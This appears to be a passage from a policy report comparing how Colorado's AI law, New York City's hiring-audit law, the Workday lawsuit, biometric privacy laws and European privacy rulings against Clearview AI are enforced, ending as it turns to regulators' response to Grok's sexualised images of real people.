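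The case for the replacement is that companies can comply with it and an enforcer can check whether they have. An investigator can determine whether a letter arrived within 30 days much more easily than whether a company took reasonable care. The new law also passed with broad support from both parties, which should make another repeal less likely.

Business groups are not fully satisfied with the new law. In July the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) warned that it could still cover "a very broad range of ordinary business activity". Companies also object to a proposal to make them name every source of an applicant's data, including the original sources of the data in a data broker's file.

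### How far breadth explains the repeal

Colorado began retreating from the law before federal pressure began. Polis had expressed doubts in 2024, and legislators voted to delay the law in 2025, four months before the executive order. The work group also published its proposal before xAI sued. The lawsuit may have sped up the replacement, since legislators who had managed only a delay in 2025 passed a complete replacement in eight days in 2026. By then, however, they also had a compromise ready and a 30 June deadline.

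The 2024 law's breadth explains more about the exemptions in its replacement. The 2024 law covered several industries that already had their own regulators, and the replacement accommodates them more. It treats insurers subject to Colorado's existing law on insurance algorithms as compliant, and exempts most health-care decisions. Lenders and schools can use notices that federal law already requires, with some additions. These changes fit the theory that a broad law unites opponents from different industries. But it is hard to tell whether they came from lobbying or from a reasonable wish to avoid duplicate paperwork, and the EU made a similar change for machinery.

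The replacement still names seven of the original eight areas, and it applies to companies of any size and to non-profit organisations. The number of industries covered therefore can't fully explain why Colorado replaced the original law. Legislators removed almost all of that law's demanding requirements, which were reasonable care, impact assessments and risk programmes. A law on hiring software alone could have contained the same duties and faced the same claims about vagueness and free speech, although it would probably have had fewer opponents.

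Colorado's treatment of chatbots supports this reading. In the same session, legislators passed a separate Chatbot Safety Act. The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* (2026) summarises the Act, which requires companies to estimate users' ages, protect teenagers from sexually explicit content, and have procedures for users who may harm themselves. Legislators were therefore still willing to impose substantial duties on AI companies when the harm was specific. But one pair of laws is weak evidence, and protecting children is popular whatever the form of the statute.

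### Other states

Colorado's change is part of a wider shift from broad AI frameworks to narrower laws that emphasise transparency. The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank that tracks state legislation, found this shift among legislators in 2025, when it followed 210 bills on private-sector AI in 42 states. In Connecticut, for example, employers who give the official notice of a mass layoff have had to disclose whether AI was involved since October 2026, according to Mills.

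California's rules on automated decisions also start on 1 January 2027, but they come under the state's general privacy law instead of a separate AI statute. Zweifel-Keegan notes that they apply only to businesses above certain thresholds, such as about $28 million in annual revenue or personal information on 100,000 consumers or households. People dealing with these businesses get a stronger right than in Colorado. With some exceptions, a business must either let them opt out of an automated decision or let them appeal to a person who can overturn it.

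## Hiring algorithms: New York City's audit law and general discrimination law

Both a city law and federal discrimination law may protect a rejected job applicant in New York City. The city's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, applies only to certain hiring and promotion software and mainly requires employers to publish statistics about it. Federal discrimination law covers every method of choosing employees, including interviews and written tests, and its main statutes are decades older than AI hiring software. No fine under the city's law appears to have become public. The best-known federal case, *Mobley v. Workday*, has not led to a finding against Workday either, but more than 15,000 applicants have joined it.

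### What Local Law 144 requires

The law covers "automated employment decision tools", which use machine learning, statistics or similar techniques to "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, defined that phrase narrowly. A tool is covered only if the employer does one of three things with its score or ranking:

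- relies on it alone;
- gives it more weight than any other criterion;
- uses it to overrule a conclusion based on other evidence, such as a recruiter's opinion.

Suppose two employers buy the same program for scoring CVs. One gives the score 40 percent of the weight in its decisions and the interview 35 percent. The other reverses these weights. Only the first has to comply with the audit law, although a biased score could keep an applicant from getting the job at either company. The research institute Data & Society had warned in its *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* that the draft rules defined the tools too narrowly.

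An employer that uses a covered tool must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell applicants that it uses the tool. Applicants can ask for a different selection process, but the employer doesn't have to offer one unless another law, such as disability law, requires it. Companies that develop and sell the software have no duties under the audit law.

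The main figure in each audit is the impact ratio, which compares how often a tool selects people from different groups:

impact ratio = a group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the most-selected group

If a program advances 50 percent of men and 30 percent of women, the impact ratio for women is 0.30 ÷ 0.50, or 0.6. Federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. Auditors must calculate ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, but do not have to do so for age or disability.

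Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.6 and keep using the program without breaking the law, though it might be breaking discrimination law.

When a tool gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. This comparison can miss bias at the top of the list. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median, so the impact ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only the top 20, and 15 of them are men, women are interviewed at a third of the men's rate.

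### Few audits, and no proof of a breach

In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) tested whether applicants could find the audits and notices. In autumn 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each. They found audits from 18 employers, about 5 percent, and notices from 13. Of the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had published an audit.

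The sample was mostly companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it provides little evidence about warehouses or restaurants. The students also didn't apply for any jobs, so they would have missed notices that employers send only to applicants.

An employer that hasn't published an audit may still have obeyed the law. It might not use a hiring algorithm, or might give the algorithm's score too little weight for the law to apply. It might also be hiding an unfavourable audit. Nobody outside the company can tell which, because employers judge for themselves whether the law covers them and don't have to disclose their decision. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Researchers can count the employers that have complied, but can't calculate how many have broken the law.

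At the researchers' request, Consumer Reports also emailed the employers, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law didn't apply to them. One company said it used automated tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York City. It isn't clear that applicants there benefited, since human recruiters can also be biased and the law doesn't require audits of their decisions.

Employers also have a reason to keep bad results private. The maximum fine under Local Law 144 is $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 for one violation that lasts a year. A federal discrimination suit could cost much more, and a published ratio of 0.6 would help the plaintiffs. Of the 386 ratios in the audits that Wright and colleagues collected, only nine were below 0.8. In a companion study, several auditors said clients had paid for audits of covered tools and then declined to publish the results.

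A larger collection of audits gives a less favourable picture of the tools. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) gathered all the audits they could find up to November 2024. Of these 116 audits, 53 percent contained at least one ratio below 0.8. The two results are compatible, because a single audit can contain a dozen or more ratios and one below 0.8 is enough to put it among the 53 percent. But the larger study shows that some employers publish unfavourable results.

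Even a high ratio may be misleading, because 83 percent of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose a tool selects 50 percent of men and 40 of the 100 applicants known to be women, for a ratio of 0.8. Another 50 applicants didn't state their sex. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them all, the true selection rate for women would be 40 out of 150, and the ratio would be about 0.53. If all 50 were women and the tool selected them all, the ratio would be 1.2.

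Gerchick and colleagues applied this calculation to the audits that reported how many applicants had missing data. In the worst case, 70 percent of the ratios could have been below 0.8. That case is unlikely because it puts everyone with missing data in the same group. When they assumed these applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the rest, the figure fell to 28 percent.

Some audits used test data instead of real hiring data, which the law allows when an employer has too little data of its own. At least one auditor gave invented applicants random scores, which can't show how the tool treats actual applicants.

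### The Comptroller's audit of the city

The New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, reviewed the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the results in December 2025. The Comptroller judged the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

Hoodline (2026) reports that DCWP relied mainly on complaints and received only two about automated hiring tools. The Comptroller's staff tested the complaint system by calling 311, the city's information line, and 75 percent of their calls never reached the department. In one case, the operator told the caller to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law. The low number of complaints is therefore weak evidence that employers were complying.

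The department had also checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, but the Comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential breaches. The review covered only companies that had published audits, so it couldn't have identified an employer that ignored the law completely. DLA Piper adds that the department didn't use its own enforcement workbook or consult the city's technology office, which had the relevant expertise.

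The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, report that it accepted ten of the Comptroller's thirteen recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly, consult technical experts and ask employers to demonstrate their tools. But it declined to investigate why it received so few complaints, to set up a process for finding breaches without them, or to investigate all the potential breaches that the Comptroller had identified. (Timko and Schmidt's firm, DCI Consulting, sells audits under the law and gains business if enforcement becomes stricter.)

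Wright and colleagues write that Local Law 144 gives the department no power to investigate proactively, but the Comptroller concluded that the law allows proactive enforcement and that the department rarely used it. The department's review of 32 companies supports the Comptroller's view, since two complaints could hardly have prompted all those checks. But reading published audits is much easier than making an employer that has disclosed nothing explain how it uses its software.

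The department has since become more active in general. Mayor Zohran Mamdani has given it more money and staff, and its new commissioner, Sam Levine, previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a new research and analytics division for complex investigations and advises companies to make a list of their automated hiring tools. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (October 2026) reported that Levine's strategy emphasised enforcing existing laws.

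A city bill from May 2026 would create an AI oversight office within the department, with an online complaint portal. New York City Council's *Local Law 25* (2026) requires a study of how automated tools affect employees. Neither measure would change which tools Local Law 144 covers.

### Suing the software company

Derek Mobley, a Black man in his forties with a disability, sued Workday in February 2023, alleging that the screening features in its personnel software discriminated against applicants by race, age and disability. More than 11,500 organisations use the software.

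The case relies on "disparate impact", a part of discrimination law that doesn't require proof of intent. If a hiring practice excludes a protected group at a disproportionate rate, the employer generally has to show that the needs of the job justify the practice. Burrows (2026) explains in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that the test for any screening device is whether it measures what the job requires. Burrows, a former chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination laws, says the agency had begun applying them to AI.

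Workday objected that it wasn't the employer of anyone who applied through its software. Mobley argued that the federal statutes still covered Workday, either as an "employment agency" or as the employers' "agent". The court rejected the first argument because nothing showed that Workday recruited candidates. But in July 2024 it accepted that Workday could be the employers' agent, which the statutes count as an employer. According to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026), the court reasoned that Workday's customers had plausibly delegated to it their traditional job of rejecting and advancing candidates.

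This ruling matters for enforcement because hundreds of employers may use the same tool. Under Local Law 144, the city would have to establish how each employer weighs the tool's scores, and it couldn't penalise the vendor. In *Mobley*, applicants to many employers can sue the vendor itself.

In May 2025 the court let the age claim proceed as a collective action, which other applicants aged 40 or over could join. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) notes that Mobley had to meet only a "low bar" at this stage. In January 2026, Workday argued that the federal age-discrimination statute doesn't protect job applicants from disparate impact, a position two federal appeals courts have taken, as HR Dive reports. The court let the age claim continue. In June, Judge Rita Lin also let applicants outside California proceed with claims under that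 state's law, according to People of Color in Tech's *California Judge Allows Discrimination Claims To Proceed* (2026).

The plaintiffs still have to show that they can sue as a group. They have asked the court to certify nationwide classes for claims of race, sex, age and disability discrimination. On 10 November 2026, Workday opposed that request and asked the court to break up the age collective. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises its arguments:

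- For most of the applicants who joined, there is "no evidence" that Workday's AI scored or ranked them.
- Each employer switches the features on and configures them, and its own recruiters decide whom to reject.
- The applicants describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that hadn't.
- The plaintiffs' expert didn't analyse age, because the data from Workday didn't include it.

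These are one side's arguments, and the judge will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. But they show that general discrimination law has the same problem of proof as the city's law, since a rejected applicant usually can't tell whether software played any part. Workday's point about recruiters also resembles the "substantially assist" test. But an employer in New York can decide privately that its recruiters have enough influence and then do nothing, while Workday has to persuade a judge, and the plaintiffs can demand documents and question its evidence.

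In 2023, iTutorGroup agreed to pay $365,000 to settle an EEOC suit, brought under general discrimination law, over software that automatically rejected older applicants. Wright and colleagues describe it as the first case about algorithmic hiring bias. The case was unusually simple because the software had an explicit age limit, which leaves much less to dispute than a program that ranks older people slightly lower on average.

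Federal agencies may bring fewer such cases. Burrows writes that the Trump administration is attacking disparate-impact protection. Private plaintiffs can continue suing without the government's help, so a change of president threatens *Mobley* less than a case that depends on the EEOC.

### Why the city's law achieved so little

The law's narrow scope alone does not explain New York's record well. The law could still cover only bias in hiring software but apply to every tool that scores or ranks applicants, whatever weight the employer gives the score, as Wright and colleagues recommend. An investigator would then only have to show that the employer used such a tool, not reconstruct how its recruiters made their decisions.

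The more serious weakness is that employers decide whether the law covers them and leave no record of the decision. The EU AI Act also lets providers of hiring software judge whether they are exempt, but it requires them to write down their reasons and register the product. A similar duty in New York would give the department a list of employers to check. It would also make a false claim of exemption riskier, because the employer would have put it in writing.

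Reliance on complaints made this weakness worse. An applicant who receives no notice has no reason to suspect a breach, so the employers that ignore the law are the least likely to attract complaints. Better call routing would help people who already know about the law, but it wouldn't reveal tools that employers haven't disclosed.

The size of the fines probably matters less. The law leaves unclear whether each applicant or job advertisement counts as a separate violation, so the maximum could be much higher than $547,500 a year. But employers had little to fear from any maximum while the department was finding almost no breaches.

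The department's priorities may have mattered as well. In testimony to the City Council, DCWP described an "education-first approach" to the law. The department also enforces rules on prices, subscriptions and working conditions across the city, so passing a separate, narrow statute didn't give hiring bias a dedicated staff. Levine's tenure offers a partial test of this explanation. If the department starts to win cases under the same definition, its earlier lack of staff and effort was probably a large part of the problem. The definition and the lack of records are more likely causes if a better-funded department still can't establish which employers the law covers.

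*Mobley* has advanced further mainly because federal discrimination law lets applicants sue, a right that a city council can also include in a narrow law. The federal statutes' breadth also helped, because they forbid discrimination by any hiring method and extend to an employer's agents, so Mobley didn't have to prove that Workday's software met a technical definition of AI. But those statutes don't require anyone to tell applicants about the software, and Workday is now using the resulting lack of evidence to challenge the collective. A notice like the one New York requires, if employers sent it, would help applicants show that a program had scored them.

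## Face and fingerprint data: similar harms under several laws

The hiring cases can't separate the effect of a law's breadth from the effect of letting injured people sue, but laws on biometric data come closer. Biometric data are measurements of the body that can identify a person, such as a fingerprint or the geometry of a face. Illinois, Texas and Washington each passed a narrow law on biometric data, but only Illinois let individuals sue under its law. Europe covers the same data in a broad privacy law. The company Clearview AI has faced cases under both that law and the Illinois one.

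### Three narrow laws

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) applies to private companies but not to state or local government. Before collecting biometric data, a company must explain in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and get the person's written consent. It must also publish a schedule for destroying the data. The Texas and Washington laws have similar aims but looser requirements.

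| | Illinois | Texas | Washington |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year passed | 2008 | 2001 | 2017 |
| Main duty | Written notice and written consent | Notice and consent | Notice, consent or a way to prevent later commercial use |
| Who can sue | Injured people | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Amount per violation | $1,000 if negligent, $5,000 if reckless or intentional | Up to $25,000 | Up to $7,500 |
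| Known activity | More than 1,300 lawsuits from 2022 to 2025 | Settlements with Meta and Google | No known lawsuit |

Washington's law is a weak test of enforcement by an attorney general because its definition of biometric data excludes anything generated from a photograph or video, which probably leaves out much face recognition. Washington has since moved towards private enforcement through a broader statute, the My Health My Data Act of 2023. It treats biometric data as health data and lets people sue if a violation of the act injures their business or property.

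Texas is a better comparison. Its law covers roughly the same data as BIPA and allows much larger penalties, but the state did not sue under it until February 2022, more than twenty years after legislators passed it.

Illinois's right to sue also went almost unused at first. Maatman and Riley, in *The Landscape of Privacy Class Actions Continued to Shift*, count about two BIPA lawsuits a year from 2008 to 2016, but 362 in 2022. Their law firm, Duane Morris, defends companies against such suits. The law's text hardly changed in those years, so the right to sue alone can't explain the increase.

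### What counts as an injury, and how often

Two Illinois Supreme Court decisions made suing under BIPA more attractive. In *Rosenbach v. Six Flags* (2019), a mother sued an amusement park that had scanned her 14-year-old son's thumb for a season pass. BIPA requires a plaintiff to be "aggrieved", and Six Flags argued that the boy wasn't because he had suffered no actual harm. The court held that a violation of his rights under the law was enough.

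Fensom, Lehmann and colleagues (2025) found in *The Who, Why, and Where of Biometric Privacy Litigation* that federal BIPA cases rose from 12 in 2018 to 173 in 2020. They consider *Rosenbach* the most important cause of the increase, though companies were also using more biometric technology. Of the 909 federal cases they examined, 52 percent involved fingerprints and 40 percent involved faces. Fingerprint claims were more common among workers, and face claims among consumers. Only 1 percent involved iris scans, probably because the main users of iris scanners are governments, which BIPA exempts.

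*Cothron v. White Castle* (2023) concerned a restaurant manager who had to scan her finger to see her pay stubs and use the company's computers. The court held 4–3 that a company commits a new violation each time it scans someone without consent or sends the scan to another company. Two weeks earlier, in *Tims v. Black Horse Carriers*, the court had ruled that people have five years to sue.

Suppose an employee scans a finger twice a day and works 200 days in a year, for a total of 400 scans.

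| Method of counting | At $1,000 | At $5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Each scan is a violation | $400,000 | $2 million |
| Each person has one claim | $1,000 | $5,000 |

Over five years, this employee could claim $2 million even at the lower rate, and 100 such employees could claim $200 million. If the employer's time clock also sent each scan to an outside payroll company, the number of violations would double.

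White Castle estimated that it could owe more than $17 billion to as many as 9,500 workers. The court said that judges could award less, which Crowell & Moring's *Ill. BIPA rulings highlight safety valve for defendants* (2023) describes as potentially the most important part of the decision. The court also invited the legislature to clarify how to calculate damages, according to Nixon Peabody's *Certain BIPA claims accrue with each collection* (2023). White Castle later settled for about $9.4 million, or roughly $1,000 per worker before legal fees.

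The theoretical totals are therefore a poor guide to what companies paid, but they gave companies a strong reason to avoid trial. The first BIPA jury found in 2022 that the railway BNSF had violated the law 45,600 times by taking truck drivers' fingerprints. At $5,000 per violation, the award came to $228 million. The judge later ordered a new trial on damages, and BNSF settled for $75 million.

### One payment per person

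In August 2024, Illinois amended BIPA so that repeated scans of the same person by the same method count as one violation. The employee in the example could now claim $1,000 or $5,000 for all the scans together, and perhaps the same again if the employer sent the data to another company. The amendment also confirmed that companies can get consent electronically.

Maatman and Riley count 427 BIPA lawsuits in 2024 and 150 in 2025, a fall of 65 percent. The amendment may explain the fall, because it made cases against small employers much less profitable for lawyers. Before the amendment, a single year of scans by 50 workers could support a claim for $20 million. An employer with 50 workers now faces about $50,000 in claims at the lower rate. A lawyer who receives a third of what the clients win would earn about $17,000, probably less than the case would cost.

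Part of the fall may have other causes, and Lexology's *BIPA complaints fall after 2024 amendment, but privacy risks remain* (2025) reports that lawyers cite several. Beecher Local's *IL biometrics privacy reforms apply to past cases, too* (2026) reports that some plaintiffs' lawyers rushed to file before the governor signed the amendment. That would have raised the 2024 total and made the later decline look steeper. Maatman and Riley think lawyers moved to claims about website tracking, where a California wiretapping law offers $5,000 per violation. Like the worker in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, private lawyers put more effort into the task that pays better.

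The amendment didn't specify whether it applied to pending cases. Three federal trial judges thought it did not. In April 2026, the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Illinois, ruled in *Clay v. Union Pacific* that it did, as ArentFox Schiff's *Damages-Limiting Amendment to BIPA Applies Retroactively* explains. The decision removes the threat of per-scan damages from pending federal cases. Illinois courts don't have to follow a federal court's reading of state law, so they could still rule differently.

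The amendment mainly helps employers that use fingerprint time clocks. A company that makes one face template for each of several million users could still owe billions of dollars.

### Facebook and Google in two states

Both users and a state attorney general sued over Facebook's face-tagging feature, which allows an unusually close comparison of private and public enforcement. The feature scanned users' photographs, made a template of each face it recognised, and suggested whom to tag. Illinois users sued under BIPA in 2015, and a judge approved a $650 million settlement in 2021. The Texas attorney general sued Facebook's parent company, Meta, in 2022 over much the same conduct, and Meta agreed in July 2024 to pay $1.4 billion over five years.

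The Texas case was brought under both the state's biometric law and its general law against deceptive business practices. The settlement was more than twice as large as the one in Illinois, but Texas has more than twice as many people. Per resident, the settlements were about $51 in Illinois and $45 in Texas. An attorney general can therefore obtain about as much per resident from a large company as private plaintiffs can.

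The bigger difference between the Illinois and Texas cases is timing. In November 2021, nine months after the Illinois settlement and three months before Texas sued, Facebook announced that it would shut down its face-recognition system and delete more than a billion templates. The company cited public concern and uncertain regulation, so BIPA was probably one of several causes, but the Texas lawsuit came too late to be one.

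The Illinois judge expected about 1.6 million users to receive at least $345 each, and awarded their lawyers $97.5 million. Texas's settlement went to the state. Private law firms worked on the Texas case too, even though the state brought it.

Google's settlements are harder to compare. Google paid $100 million in Illinois over face grouping in Google Photos. In May 2025 it agreed to pay Texas $1.375 billion to settle claims that it had tracked people's locations without permission, misled them about private browsing, and collected face and voice data without consent. Only the face and voice claims concerned the biometric law, and the settlement didn't specify how much of the payment was for them.

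Texas's law seems to have influenced companies even before the state enforced it. When Google released a feature in 2018 that matched users' selfies with faces in museum paintings, it didn't offer it in Illinois or Texas. The threat of a $25,000 penalty may have been enough to make a well-advised company cautious. But Google lost little by withholding the feature, and the same threat didn't stop Facebook from tagging faces in Texas for a decade.

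### Clearview AI in American courts

Clearview AI copies photographs from public websites, including social media, and uses AI to convert each face into numbers that describe its geometry. A customer can upload a picture of a stranger and receive other pictures of the same person, with links to the websites where they appeared. The database contains more than 60 billion images, according to the National Law Review. *In re Clearview AI* (Hamilton, 2026), a Seventh Circuit ruling, notes that a search can reveal someone's relationships, politics and religion as well as their name.

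Few people knew about Clearview until The New York Times described it in January 2020. Lawsuits soon followed in Illinois and New York. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) sued under BIPA and settled in May 2022. Clearview, whose customers had included private businesses, accepted a permanent ban on giving private parties access to its database unless they complied with BIPA. It also accepted a five-year ban on selling to Illinois's state and local agencies, including the police, and had to let Illinois residents opt out of search results.

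A separate group of class actions sought money, but Clearview didn't have enough to pay the claims. The lawyers negotiated a payment equivalent to 23 percent of the company, or about $52 million based on Clearview's estimated value of $225 million. People would be paid only if Clearview went public or was sold, or if a court-appointed official sold the stake or demanded a share of revenue instead. Critics objected that victims would profit from the growth of the business that had scanned their faces.

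Hamilton and the other two judges cancelled approval of that settlement in July 2026 because the people with the weakest claims had no representative of their own. The settlement would have given each Illinois resident ten shares of the fund, each resident of California, New York or Virginia five, and everyone else one. The judges found nothing inherently wrong with paying people through a stake in the company, or with leaving out an order that it change its business. The case has returned to the trial court, and the class has received nothing.

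The ten-to-one ratio is evidence in favour of harm-specific laws. Residents of most states could rely only on a general claim that Clearview had enriched itself unjustly, which Hamilton calls "speculative". The California, New York and Virginia claims were stronger, but none of those laws was aimed at biometric data, and the trial judge considered them "novel and untested". BIPA gave Illinois residents fixed damages and duties that matched what Clearview had done. (General law can work better in an agency's hands, as when the Federal Trade Commission acted against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid over face recognition.)

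Broad privacy laws have also changed some of Clearview's conduct. California and Virginia now cover biometric data in their general consumer-privacy statutes, and Clearview extended its opt-out to residents of both states. It has not extended the opt-out to residents of New York, where the state senate passed a biometric privacy bill in June 2026.

An opt-out is a modest change, since people can use it only if they know the company exists. Bloomberg Law's *Clearview AI Biometric Deal Faces Renewed Pushback From States* (2025) reports that a bipartisan group of states wanted at least a nationwide opt-out. Clearview still sells to American government agencies. Kimery's *Clearview AI operational at BIA months before new facial recognition procurement* (2026) describes Clearview's use by the Bureau of Indian Affairs, which wanted six accounts for missing-person cases.

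### Clearview AI under Europe's privacy law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers almost every use of personal data, from mailing lists to medical records. A company needs a legal basis for using personal data, must tell people about that use, and must let them see their data and sometimes have it deleted. Biometric data that identifies someone receives extra protection. Regulators can fine a company up to €20 million or 4 percent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher, and individuals can claim compensation in court.

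Britain kept nearly the same rules after leaving the EU. In 2021, Privacy International and other groups complained about Clearview in five jurisdictions. According to Privacy International's *Clearview and the long arm of the law*, regulators found its conduct illegal "across the board". They objected mainly that Clearview had collected people's photographs and made face templates from them without a legal basis or proper notice.

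| Country | Year | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | 2022 | €20 million |
| United Kingdom | 2022 | £7.5 million |
| Greece | 2022 | €20 million |
| France | 2022 | €20 million, plus €5.2 million in 2023 for failing to comply |
| Netherlands | 2024 | €30.5 million |

Austria's regulator also found violations but imposed no fine. The other regulators ordered Clearview to stop collecting their residents' data or to delete what it had. The company had no office in the EU, so no single authority could take the lead, and each had to bring its own case.

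The fines in the four EU countries total about €96 million, but Clearview isn't known to have paid any of them. It has no European office or known European assets for regulators to seize. Vlačihová's *60 miliard tváří*, an article on the Czech site Lupa.cz, treats the case as a test of Europe's enforcement tools and concludes that the test isn't going well.

Deletion has been no more successful. After the French fine, Clearview's chief executive at the time, Hoan Ton-That, said the company couldn't delete French residents' data because it couldn't tell from a public photograph whether someone lived in France. The difficulty is real, but the company created it by collecting faces without finding out where people lived.

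Some regulators have looked for parties other than Clearview to hold responsible. Sweden's regulator fined the police about €250,000 in 2021 for using Clearview, under a separate law on police data. Feiner reports in *Dutch regulator slaps Clearview AI with $33 million fine* that the Dutch regulator considered whether it could hold Clearview's directors personally liable. In October 2025 the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint against the company and its managers. A conviction could make it risky for the managers to travel to Europe.

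Clearview has contested the British fine in court. A tribunal cancelled it in 2023, ruling that the regulator had no jurisdiction over services to foreign police and security agencies. A higher tribunal largely reversed that decision in October 2025, and Clearview appealed again. Rijo (2026), in *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*, sets out the three issues that the Court of Appeal heard from 19 to 21 October 2026:

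- whether Clearview itself monitors the behaviour of people in Britain, which would bring a foreign company under the law;
- whether its work is sufficiently related to monitoring by its customers;
- whether that work is exempt because the customers are foreign governments.

Privacy International argues that Clearview must lose if it is doing the monitoring itself, because Clearview doesn't claim a government's immunity for its own activities. *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* (Burt, 2026) reports that Clearview denies that face recognition amounts to monitoring behaviour and warns that a deletion order could end its business. The court had apparently not ruled by early December. Even if the regulator wins, a tribunal must still consider Clearview's other objections to the fine.

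The GDPR's breadth let regulators act against a business that its drafters may not have foreseen. The first European fine and the ACLU settlement both came about two years after The New York Times article. The Illinois case did more to change whom Clearview sells to, but the comparison is better evidence about jurisdiction than about breadth, because an American court can enforce an order against an American company much more easily than a regulator in Rome can.

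### The AI Act's biometric bans

The EU later added bans aimed directly at these practices. Since February 2025, the EU AI Act has prohibited AI systems that create or expand face-recognition databases through untargeted scraping of images from the internet or security cameras. It has also prohibited systems that use biometric data to infer someone's race, political opinions, religion or sexual orientation, with an exception for some police work.

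The Act also bans police from using real-time face recognition in public places, with three main exceptions: looking for missing people and victims of certain crimes, preventing an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and finding suspects in serious crimes. A country must pass a law before its police can use these exceptions, and a judge or independent authority must normally approve each use in advance. Police can still use face recognition on recorded footage. The Act treats this use as high-risk, so its main requirements for such systems don't apply until December 2027.

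No authority is known to have fined anyone under these bans. The scraping ban closely describes Clearview's business but may not apply to it. The Act generally covers a foreign company only if it supplies an AI system in the EU or if someone uses the system's output there, and Clearview says it has no EU customers. The GDPR can apply wherever the customers are, because the people in the photographs are in Europe, so here the older, broader law probably reaches further than the specific ban. PimEyes, a face-search website open to the public, might be a clearer test of the ban because people in Europe can use it.

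### Lawyers' fees and technical breaches

Business groups argue that BIPA rewards lawyers for finding missing paperwork. The Institute for Legal Reform (2026), part of the US Chamber of Commerce, objects to "no-injury lawsuits and extraordinary statutory damages". Maatman and Riley describe a wider business model in privacy law, in which lawyers send nearly identical complaints to many companies and hope for quick settlements.

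Some of the evidence supports them. Someone who presses a finger on a time clock twice a day knows the employer is scanning it, even without a written notice. The fall in lawsuits after the 2024 amendment also suggests that lawyers had chosen cases based on the size of the damages and not just the seriousness of the breach. In the Clearview case, none of the eight original representatives of the class accepted the settlement, so the lead lawyers replaced them with four others. Hamilton calls this a potential "red flag".

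In *Rosenbach*, the Illinois Supreme Court answered part of the criticism. It reasoned that people can change a stolen password but not a fingerprint, so a law that waited for identity theft would come too late to help them. The court also thought that compliance would cost companies little compared with the harm it could prevent. A company that obtains consent before the first scan avoids per-scan damages. It may also avoid BIPA by keeping less data. In *Barnett v. Apple*, an Illinois appeals court held that Apple didn't possess its customers' face and fingerprint data because the data stayed on their own devices (Illinois General Assembly, *2023 Case Report*, 2023).

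Legal fees are also harder to avoid than critics suggest. Few people would pay a lawyer to recover $1,000, so without class actions, enforcement would mostly depend on an attorney general. Under that approach, Texas went two decades without a lawsuit before reaching two very large settlements, and Washington has had no known cases. The 2024 amendment is a reasonable compromise for large employers and online platforms, where many small claims still add up. For small employers, it may have removed most of the threat, because private lawyers would now decline these cases and Illinois didn't assign them to a public agency.

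A more serious weakness of private enforcement is that lawyers need defendants who can pay. Many solvent companies settled lawsuits over their fingerprint clocks, but Clearview, which scanned billions of photographs without asking permission, didn't have the money for a cash settlement. The lawsuit that most restricted its sales came from the ACLU, a non-profit that wanted a court order more than damages. BIPA made that lawsuit possible too, because it lets people seek an injunction as well as money.

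## Grok's sexualised images under European and British law

In late 2025 and early 2026, people used Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to make sexual pictures of real women and children on the social network X. The EU and Britain both had broad laws on online platforms and personal data, but neither had a law in force against nudification tools. Regulators opened cases under the broad laws within weeks. By early December 2026, none of those cases was known to have led to a finding or a fine over the pictures, but new prohibitions had been passed and were in force.

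### The pictures

An X user could give Grok a photograph of someone and, with a short request, have it show that person undressed or in a sexual pose. Grok had its own account on X, so the results could spread there immediately. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated this figure from a sample of Grok's pictures, so the true number could be higher or lower. The group counted sexualised images of children, some of which may not meet the legal definition of abuse material.

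Vergnolle attributes the scandal to weak safeguards. Press reports based on internal documents suggested that the team responsible for preventing serious harm from Grok had only two or three people for most of 2025. Grok had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users by the end of that year.

Simmons & Simmons' *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act* (2026) describes the restrictions X announced on 14 January 2026. Grok would no longer edit photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothes. It would also stop generating pictures of real people in bikinis or underwear in countries where such pictures were illegal.

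### The EU's Digital Services Act

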